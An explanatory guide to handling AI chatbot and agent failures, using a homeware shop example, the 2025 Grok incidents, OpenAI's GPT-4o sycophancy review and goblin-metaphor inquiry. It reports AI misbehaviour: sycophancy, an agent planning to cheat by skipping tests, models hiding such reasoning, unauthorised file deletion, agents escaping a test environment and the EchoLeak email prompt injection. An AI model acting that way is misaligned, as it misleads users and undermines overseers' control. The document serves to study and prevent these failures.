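If the chatbot fails in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing the failure in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. For a 95% chance, the number of runs, n, must be large enough that 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.99 gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
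|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by p. The same rule helps interpret a test that finds no failures. After 300 safe runs, the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, but the rate may not be zero. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop's 2,000 weekly questions would still produce about two dangerous answers a week.

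The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the copy matches the original conditions. If the software stores the first answer and returns it each time, 299 runs provide no more evidence than one. If the copy lacks the memory entry that caused the problem, the failure may never appear in testing.

An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies will produce about three false alarms in 299 runs, so a person should read every flagged answer. The grader will also miss some real failures, and reviewers can estimate how many by reading a sample of the answers it passed. Reading answers about suicide or sexual violence can be distressing, and Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks and rotation for people who handle such material.

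### When the failure does not come back

A report may be true even if nobody can reproduce it. The failure may be too rare to show up in the number of runs tried, or the company may have changed the model since it happened. The answer may also have depended on a web page that has changed, or on a version of the product that only some users received. A real problem can also look like normal variation at first, as complaints about Claude Code did in spring 2026.

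The shop can use a saved log to check whether the chatbot gave the reported answer, even if 1,000 new runs are all safe. The new runs help estimate how often the failure happens under the conditions tested. Without a log, the shop may have only a screenshot, which someone could have edited, so it should weigh the possible harm against the effort of acting. Sending questions about mixing cleaning products to a person for a few days takes little effort, so the shop can do that based on one plausible screenshot. It should record the report as unconfirmed and keep it open, because a second customer may supply the missing details.

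### What reviewers may read

To confirm a report, someone usually has to read a private conversation, and companies limit who may do this and how much they see. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when the company's systems flag a user who may be planning violence, trained reviewers may read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They have limited access, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality and data protection requirements.

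A faulty answer about limescale remover gives the shop less reason to look so far. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation limits companies to the personal data they need for a specified purpose. To check report 4127, a reviewer needs the conversation that the customer agreed to attach and perhaps the memory entries that influenced the reply, but not the customer's other chats about curtains and delivery times. To find out whether other people received the same advice, the shop can search its logs automatically for the two products and show a reviewer only the matching passages, without names.

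Privacy measures can also remove the evidence a reviewer needs. Microsoft's blog describes minimal logging, short retention periods and anonymised inputs as sensible defaults, but says they make it harder to establish what a user saw. In Microsoft's agent workflow, technical traces are kept for 90 days by default, while records of approval decisions are kept for the investigation plus three years. If a customer reports an answer after four months, the company may still know who approved an agent's action but no longer have the trace of what the agent did. Microsoft advises companies to settle this trade-off before an incident. One reasonable compromise is to delete chats after a short period unless they have been reported, and keep those longer.

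### Choosing an emergency measure

Microsoft's readiness guide calls for at least one containment measure that a team can carry out within 60 minutes without knowing the cause. The table compares the main options, with rough times that assume the company has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the prompt | Minutes to hours | May change answers on unrelated subjects | The model follows the new instruction only some of the time |
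| Roll back | Minutes to hours for a prompt or code, about a day for a large model | Users lose improvements, and old faults return | The older version has the same fault, or the fault is in another part |
| Switch off a feature | Minutes | Harmless uses stop as well | Users can still reach the feature through another app or the API |
| Restrict it to some users | Hours | Some harmless users lose access, and the rest remain exposed | People who cause or suffer the harm are among those who keep access |
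| Take the product offline | Minutes | Everyone loses the service, including people who depend on it | The switch does not work, or the product returns with the same fault |

A prompt patch is tempting because almost anyone with access can write one. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Drew Breunig examined Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many short additions that looked like fixes for problems discovered after release. One stated that Donald Trump was president, a fact too recent for the model's training data. Such additions can be harmless, but each one may conflict with the other instructions.

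Under San José's plan, staff consider how long a workaround should last, for example four hours or two weeks. Setting a date to remove the patch would help the shop avoid leaving an emergency line in the prompt for years. OpenAI also used a prompt patch as a stopgap before rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Rollback is a good choice when the problem began just after an update and the earlier version worked well. ODGA adds that the agency should already have validated the earlier version. If customers received the bleach advice both before and after the update, a rollback would undo any improvements from the update without stopping the advice.

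Switching off one feature limits the disruption if the engineers built separate switches. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organisations without fine control over an AI system may shut down more of it than they need to. The shop could stop an agent from placing orders but leave product searches running. For a chatbot with contaminated memory, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting the memory and isolating the session. An emergency filter can also block a known phrase in minutes, but Microsoft's blog recommends block lists only as a temporary measure because attackers change their wording.

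Restricting a feature to some users, as xAI later did with Grok's image generation, works best when the risk is concentrated in a group the company can identify. Removing a companion chatbot from children's accounts may protect them, although some children will have given a false age. Limiting a feature to paying customers reduces use and makes people easier to trace, but those customers can still receive harmful answers.

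A full shutdown gives the most protection, but only if it works. Microsoft's agent workflow classifies a kill switch failure as a high-severity incident in its own right. San José requires managers to have an alternative ready for critical systems. The shop can replace its chatbot with an email address for a night, but a hospital or a crisis service would need a better substitute in place before an emergency.

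The team should choose the narrowest measure it can trust to stop the harm. If it is unsure whether a narrow measure will work and the harm is irreversible, it should start with a broad one and relax it later, since a few hours without a chatbot do less lasting harm than an injury. The shop might add its line about combining products, run the customer's question repeatedly, and shut the chatbot down if even one answer is dangerous.

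These measures don't reach customers who already have the advice, so the shop should search its logs for similar replies and warn the people who received them, starting tonight. Microsoft recommends extending the first measure to related variants over the next 24 hours. Here, staff would look at other acids, rooms and ways of asking. Microsoft also recommends monitoring more closely for a period after each of these steps and after the lasting repair.

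### Grok in May and July 2025

Two failures of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how these choices worked in practice. People on the social network X can ask Grok a question by typing @grok in a post. It replies in public, so a bad answer can spread well beyond the person who asked.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X, according to an xAI statement that Platformer quotes. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. For several hours that day, Grok made remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as a user's request to confirm a baseball player's salary.

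The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that the person responsible had got around its code review. It did not name the person or say when it removed the change, so how long the failure lasted is less certain than when it began. Grok gave users what it said was the text of the instruction, but chatbots often invent such details. Platformer's account is critical of xAI, and its author discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic, a competitor, but the main facts come from xAI's statement and public posts.

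xAI made three promises after the May failure. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. It had also had a warning in February, when users found that a prompt update had blocked Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company reversed that change and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

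It is also unclear when the May failure ended. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, says that Grok appeared to operate normally the next day. But when someone later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, it expressed doubt about the accepted figure of 6 million. xAI blamed this answer on the earlier unauthorised change. If xAI had already removed that change, its explanation does not show why the effects continued.

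The second failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI later said that an update to code upstream of the @grok bot had added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. These included instructions to be extremely sceptical and to mention any news connected with a post.

Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references that the user had not asked for. Grok also reportedly insulted Turkey's president. According to eWeek, Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation, and a court ordered restrictions on access to the chatbot's content.

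xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. It disabled @grok on X at about 3:13 p.m., so the update had been live for just over 16 hours. Even if staff saw the first bad reply as late as noon, more than three hours passed before they stopped the bot. Microsoft's example scale allows one hour for a critical incident, and Grok was publishing praise of Hitler to a large audience. xAI says it disabled the bot because of increased abusive use, which suggests that staff may at first have hoped to deal with the problem while it kept running.

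To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system, such as a line of the prompt, and measure the effect. They identified three lines of the prompt. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to continue the hatred already in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

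This also explains why Grok might have given an ordinary answer to someone who asked it only the user's final question. To reproduce the failure, a tester also needed the earlier posts. xAI used the original threads to check its fix, which would have been difficult if it had deleted the public replies without keeping copies.

Disabling the bot on X suited the fault fairly well. xAI says the language model was not the cause and that other services using Grok's models were unaffected. Returning to an earlier model would have left the old instructions in place, while the shutdown stopped the replies without closing the other services. xAI then deleted the added instructions, removed the outdated code and restructured the system around it. It also introduced more monitoring and more checks before release, and promised again to publish the new prompt.

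The checks promised in May were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but a similar failure occurred in July when a change to the surrounding code introduced the harmful text. The prompt published on GitHub would not necessarily show instructions that other code added later. Reviewers would have needed to inspect the complete text sent to the model.

The delay in noticing the problem is harder to excuse, because xAI had promised a monitoring team. The update went live at 11 p.m., and staff didn't notice the problem until the next morning. xAI's statement doesn't make clear whether anyone was watching overnight, or whether the update went through the full tests xAI describes for new models. The update may have skipped them, or the tests may not have included threads with extremist posts.

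The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and argues that the trouble came from Musk's efforts to give the chatbot his own political outlook. The Decoder also found that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had good empirical support. This instruction is narrower than the one xAI blamed. The ablations are fairly direct evidence that the old wording contributed to Grok's behavior, but they do not explain why xAI had written such instructions.

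Within days, xAI had to patch the prompt again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new Grok 4 model looked up Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. By 13 July, xAI had added an instruction against this and said it was working on a fix to the model itself. Two days later it announced another revision, which also addressed a lingering effect of the earlier failure. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about its own behaviour and answered "MechaHitler".

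## Reviewing the failure

Once the shop's chatbot has stopped recommending limescale remover on top of bleach, staff can ask why it gave that advice and why nobody noticed before a customer wrote in. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's first book on running reliable services, lists events that should lead to a written review. They include data loss, a rollback, a slow repair and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem before any alarm went off. Google tells teams to agree on these criteria in advance, and it lets anyone with a stake in an incident request a review. Most unsafe outputs would qualify as monitoring failures, because they set off no alarm.

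### What a review contains

A good review has six parts. The table shows how the shop might fill them in.

| Part | Entry in the shop's review |
|---|---|
| Timeline | 10 February: a new system prompt asks for short, upbeat replies. 11 February: the first dangerous reply in the logs. 3 March, 18:42: the chat behind report 4127. 3 March, 21:15: staff add a line that sends questions about combining products to a person. |
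| People affected | 57 customers got the advice and one reported it. Staff have written to the 49 who left an address. Three say they breathed in fumes. |
| Contributing causes | The prompt favoured agreement and had no rule about mixing products. The filter looked only for weapons and self-harm. The tests before release had no question about two products at once. |
| Missed signals | On 19 February a support worker wrote in the team chat that the bot "says yes to everything". Nobody had the job of following up such remarks. |
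| Decisions and reasons | The online sales manager approved the prompt because sales rose during a week's trial, and skipped the safety test because the change seemed to concern only tone. |
| Actions | Add questions about combining products to the tests that run before every prompt change. Owner: the web manager. Due: 20 March. |

The shop lists several causes because any one of three safeguards (the prompt, the filter or the tests) could have prevented the harm. If staff fixed only the prompt's wording, the filter and tests would still let the next bad prompt through.

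Google's later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, compares a bad and a good review of one real outage. An automatic process for retiring a rack of servers failed partway, so staff ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty. The software treated the empty list as no filter and within minutes erased the disks of every machine of that kind in the world. Few users noticed, because Google had spare capacity, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

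The bad review blames one engineer alone, and its only preventive action is to make people less prone to error. Its other actions use verbs such as "improve", so nobody can check whether they are done. The review has four owners and came out four months after the outage. Google's good review came out within a week, and each of its actions has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can verify, such as an alert that goes off when more than a set share of machines disappears.

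A similar failure happened three years later, but Google says the actions from the first review greatly reduced how far and how fast it spread. That is a realistic measure of success, even though the review didn't prevent every recurrence.

### Blameless review and its critics

The people who know most about a failure often helped cause it, so a review depends on what they are willing to say. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a Kitchen Soap post that John Allspaw first wrote for the online marketplace, argues for "blameless" reviews, in which engineers can describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw reasons that an engineer who expects a reprimand will leave out details. Managers then learn less about how people really work, faults stay hidden, and someone else repeats the mistake.

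Reviewers ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. The shop's sales manager believed that a change of tone could not make the chatbot dangerous. Other people at the shop probably believe the same, and they will go on believing it if the shop only replaces the manager. Allspaw denies that this approach frees anyone from accountability, because engineers who made a mistake have to give a full account of it and help prevent the next one.

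The argument rests on incentives, and neither Allspaw nor Google measures the effect. Google credits its review culture with fewer outages but does not compare its teams with others that assign blame.

Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems*, a blog post about software management, argues that many companies have slid from blameless review into no accountability. Blameless review came from aviation and medicine, where disasters are rare and someone who admits a mistake may fear criminal charges. Software incidents happen every week, most are minor, and admitting to one carries little risk. Stay SaaSy wants every review to assign the fault to one person or team, or to a leader if nobody owned the job. It wants the consequences to be proportionate, which often means there are none.

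That comparison works for a five-minute outage but less well for an AI product whose answers can contribute to a death, because by Stay SaaSy's own reasoning, staff most need reassurance in such cases. Looking for a single culprit is also a poor way to review a failure like ChatGPT's sycophancy, which several changes seem to have caused together.

The complaint about leaders is harder to answer. In a hypothetical example from Google, a vice president says at a meeting that someone must have known the change was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer shifts the discussion to whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. The new wording protects the person who gave the warning, or failed to, but it also leaves out the fair question of who had the power to act on the warning and chose not to.

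A review can answer that question without punishing candour. It can state that the release manager read the testers' note on 24 April and approved the launch because the trial results were good. This names a role, a decision and a reason, so anyone can judge whether the reason was adequate. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* similarly says that engineering teams should talk openly about mistakes and then look beneath them for the causes. Protection matters most for people who disclose what nobody else knew. An executive's approval of a launch is usually on record already, so a review loses little information by naming it.

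In a blameless review, reviewers also assume that people had good intentions. The company needs a separate disciplinary inquiry if someone sabotages a prompt or deliberately bypasses code review, which xAI said happened with the Grok edit in May 2025. Those reviewing the failure can still ask how one person could make the change alone.

### OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a good test of these ideas because some OpenAI staff were uneasy about the model and the company launched it anyway. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had given it five major updates in a year. For each update, staff train the model on ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

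The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. A modest change in weight can therefore change which answer training favours, even if each signal is useful by itself.

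The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

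The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up votes, which training had just taught the model to earn. If the homeware shop rewarded its chatbot for pleasing customers, a test that asked whether customers were pleased would add no protection.

Experienced staff had also spent time talking with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to these concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

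The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, then patched the prompt and began a rollback that took a day. As a result, some users had the new version for up to five days.

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It does not mention the testers' unease or the decision to override it. The software developer Simon Willison found this account relatively thin, but compared the longer one, published on 2 May, to a good review of an outage.

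The longer review deserves much of that praise. OpenAI explains why each check missed the problem and identifies one of its decisions as a mistake. But it doesn't say how many people were affected, and it describes its account of the causes as an early assessment. It also doesn't report retraining the model without the vote signal, which would have been expensive but could have separated the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

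Employees later gave a fuller account to the *New York Times*. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

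OpenAI wrote in its review that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion in the channel never became a formal test finding. Still, OpenAI's version gives the impression of vague unease, whereas the employees say colleagues had identified sycophancy by name before launch.

The investigation also starts the story in March, a month before the launch that begins OpenAI's own timeline. That month, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

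The rollback was also incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from late March that it described as more balanced, but Altman wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span a much longer period than the few days the April update was live, so nobody can attribute them to that update. They show what the review might have had to consider if it had included a section on the people affected. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had little basis for counting such cases.

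### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launch, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI did not say who would be responsible for any of these actions or when they would be done.

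GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These improvements are some evidence of better testing, but they don't show whether testers with concerns can now stop a launch.

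On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a use of feedback that fits the lesson of April 2025. AI models search past conversations for points where the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. OpenAI says it does not use sentiment as a training target. The post is about finding faults and does not specify how much weight votes carry in training.

The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Data on daily return visits had helped get the April update released despite testers' concerns.

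OpenAI's record on openness is mixed. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, describes a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing unintended model behaviour. OpenAI released six reports of such behaviour with the framework. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the process covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight.

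Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that it had not disclosed one incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI's 2025 promise was about announcing model updates, so withholding this incident did not strictly break it.

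Complaints about flattery have also continued. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users consider ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, though its reporter's five informal tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, said OpenAI was putting more and more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree when it should. Neither article is strong evidence of how often the model flatters people.

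Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's most important promise, to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing a yearly list of the updates it delayed over behaviour, with its reasons.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In its first explanation of the sycophancy, OpenAI had also promised users a choice of personalities. Training for one of these, "Nerdy", produced the goblin metaphors. OpenAI documented the search for their cause in unusual detail.

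OpenAI staff began looking for verbal tics in ChatGPT's responses in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the chatbot had become oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to check that word too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The number of mentions did not seem alarming, so staff did not investigate further until there was a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

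This time staff found that the creatures were concentrated in one setting. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". All the other responses, 97.5% of the total, contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by its share of responses gives a relative rate for each group, and dividing one rate by the other compares them:

**(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78**

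A mention was therefore about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. (If some responses contain several goblins, 78 strictly compares mentions per response.)

This helped staff narrow their search, but they still did not know the cause. The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which might have been enough to make the model mention goblins. People who choose such a personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. To separate these explanations, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during training. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by creature words would do so in about half of them. Because the compared answers were for the same task, differences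 in what users asked could not explain the result.

The reward explained why goblins were common in answers written with the Nerdy prompt but not why they appeared elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied it only to answers written with that prompt. Staff tracked the rate of goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower.

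Reusing the model's own answers as training examples can strengthen such a habit. Playful answers earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins. When developers use those answers in the next round of fine-tuning, the model learns to mention goblins as part of its ordinary style and does so more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

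OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in one version of GPT-5.4 after Nerdy was retired, which supports the diagnosis. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before staff found the cause, and that model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

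Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. Retraining the model without the faulty reward and data would have been expensive for such a minor problem, so OpenAI added a line to the prompt instead. The line discourages words such as "goblin" and "pigeon" but doesn't remove the learned tendency to use them. OpenAI showed this by publishing a command that deletes the line for users who want the model to use those words again.

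The inquiry succeeded partly because a computer can count how often a model mentions goblins. Flattery is much harder to count because "that's a good idea" is sometimes true, so an investigator would need a reliable grader before comparing reward scores in the same way. About four months passed between the first count and the retirement of Nerdy, and in that time the goblin habit entered another model's training data. A tendency to agree with dangerous plans could also spread through training data.

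### Records for agents that take actions

A reviewer can often understand a chatbot's failure by reading the conversation, but an agent also takes actions, and its messages may reveal little about them. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for four bottles of limescale remover. The agent replies "I've ordered your limescale remover", and 40 bottles arrive. The ordering tool may have accepted each order but returned an error, so the agent placed the order ten times. The customer's basket may already have held 36 bottles. Or someone may have hidden in a product review an instruction to buy more. Each cause needs a different repair, but the chat looks the same in all three cases.

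Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for telling such cases apart. They sort contributing causes into three groups:

- System factors are part of the agent wherever anyone uses it: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the surrounding code.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as unclear instructions, a tool that fails or has too much access, and false or malicious information.
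- Cognitive errors are visible faults in what the agent did. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course or carry out a good one badly. The term is a way of sorting behaviour and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

If the 40 bottles came from repeated orders, the review might find a fault in each group: the tool returned a false error, the agent didn't check the list of orders before trying again, and the surrounding code set no limit on identical purchases. The shop, its software supplier and the model's developer could each fix a different part.

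To test these explanations, investigators need records that most published reviews and incident databases lack. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should include in an incident report from more sensitive material that it should keep and show to investigators on request.

| Record | What it can settle | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outside text | Whether an instruction came from the user, the company or a web page | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs, with times |
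| Tool calls | What the agent did, and whether a tool failed | The tool's name, version and abilities | Each call, answer and error |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could act alone, and who gave it access | Which logins or keys the tool requires | How the agent got access |
| State of the tool | What the action changed | Usually nothing | Contents before, during and after, such as a shopping basket |
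| Intermediate reasoning | Whether the model misread the task or noticed a risk | Redacted extracts | The complete text |
| Version and settings | Whether a recent update caused the fault, and how to rerun it | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | Change logs and, in severe cases, access to the system |

The permissions row matters in cases like those in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary of reports by developers who lost files and entire databases. The developers said the model had acted without authorisation. It could have bypassed an approval step, or had permission to delete one folder and deleted another, or a user may have allowed all deletions weeks earlier and forgotten. The tool calls and permission settings would show which of these happened, even if the user misremembered.

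Intermediate reasoning, the text that many models write before they act, can reveal what a model planned to do, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. However, Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for such reasoning led them to hide the behaviour. Reviewers should therefore check the reasoning against the tool calls, and rely on the tool calls where the two disagree.

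EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can learn without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had missed both the malicious text and the leak, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised that it came from elsewhere and obeyed anyway. A developer might respond to the first problem with clearer labels on outside text and to the second with further training. Without the records, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the company's fix addressed the cause.

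Keeping so much data puts users' privacy at risk, because the logs may contain their emails, purchases and passwords. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so a full review may be impossible. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending storage when an investigation needs it, and keeping complete logs longer for agents that handle money or other risky tasks. They worked through only one case, EchoLeak, and had no private records for it, so they have not yet shown how often complete records would establish the cause of a failure.

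A more recent review, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does use such evidence. It covers agents that broke out of a test environment, and it includes a dated timeline, extracts from the agents' reasoning and a description of an early signal that didn't reach the leaders in charge. It appeared alongside an independent inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

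### A checklist for published reviews

Google has senior engineers check a draft review for completeness before it circulates. They ask whether the team saved the key data, assessed the full impact, looked deeply enough for the cause, set suitable actions and told the right people. The questions below are for readers outside the company, who have less information and more reason to be suspicious, and use OpenAI's GPT-4o review of 2 May 2025 as an example. A "no" may only mean that the company kept the answer in an internal version, but outside readers can't give credit for unpublished work.

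| Question | Warning sign | OpenAI's GPT-4o review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the timeline begin with the first warning? | It begins with the launch or the first news story | No. It starts in April, though leaders received worrying emails in March |
| Does the company count or estimate the people affected? | "Some users" | No |
| Does it explain why each check missed the failure? | It describes only the trigger | Yes |
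| Did staff test the suspected cause, for example by removing it? | "May have contributed", with no plan to find out | Not in the review |
| Does it report who raised concerns, and what happened next? | It presents the failure as unforeseeable | Partly. Employees later described a more specific warning |
| Does it name the decision, the role responsible and the reason? | "Mistakes were made" | Partly. It gives the decision and reason but no role |
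| Does each action have an owner, a date and a result that someone can check? | "Improve", "strengthen", "take seriously" | No, though adding sycophancy tests is a checkable step |
| Do the actions change the system as well as people's habits? | More training and reminders to be careful | Yes |
| Does it state what the emergency measure left unrepaired? | It treats a rollback as a cure | No. The restored version was sycophantic too |
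| Did it appear while people still remembered the details? | Months of silence | Yes, four days after the rollback began |
| For an agent, does it cover tool calls and permissions? | It quotes only the agent's own explanation | Does not apply |
| Has the company reported back on its promises? | The next review makes the same promises | Only in part, through later posts on related subjects |

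## Changing the prompt

The emergency line in the shop's prompt still sends every question about combining products to a person, so staff spend part of each day answering harmless ones, such as whether washing-up liquid is safe in warm water. They need a lasting prompt that stops the dangerous advice and lets the chatbot answer everything else.

Anyone with access can edit a prompt in a minute, but one edit can change answers on many other subjects. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general advice to the prompts of two small open models and tested them on three tasks with 30 cases each. With one model, generic rules raised correct data-extraction answers from 4 to 22, but answers that both cited their source and gave the expected facts fell from 26 to 9. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, treats every prompt change like a code change that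 needs its own tests before release.

### Building the test set

Staff start with the conversation in report 4127 and the other 56 in which the chatbot gave the same advice. They then write variations that replace limescale remover with vinegar, call bleach by a brand name, include spelling mistakes, or mention the bleach a dozen messages before the question. Real messages are useful because people who invent test questions tend to write them too clearly. *AskALCF* (2026), a paper on a support assistant for users of high-performance computers, describes reducing 3,495 saved sessions to 1,512 distinct questions, which the developers could replay on a changed system.

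The shop chooses 60 dangerous questions and sets 20 aside until the prompt's wording is final, because a prompt repeatedly edited against the same questions may work only on those questions.

The test set also needs harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, such as "Can I mix your floor cleaner with warm water?" or "Can I buy bleach and limescale remover in one order?" Without them, a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score.

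Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that system prompts tend to push models in exactly this direction. They ran 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt and separated a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its general willingness to refuse. Their measure of the ability is

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

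where H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.56. A sterner prompt that raises refusals of harmful requests to 96% without changing d′ will also raise refusals of harmless ones to about 21%.

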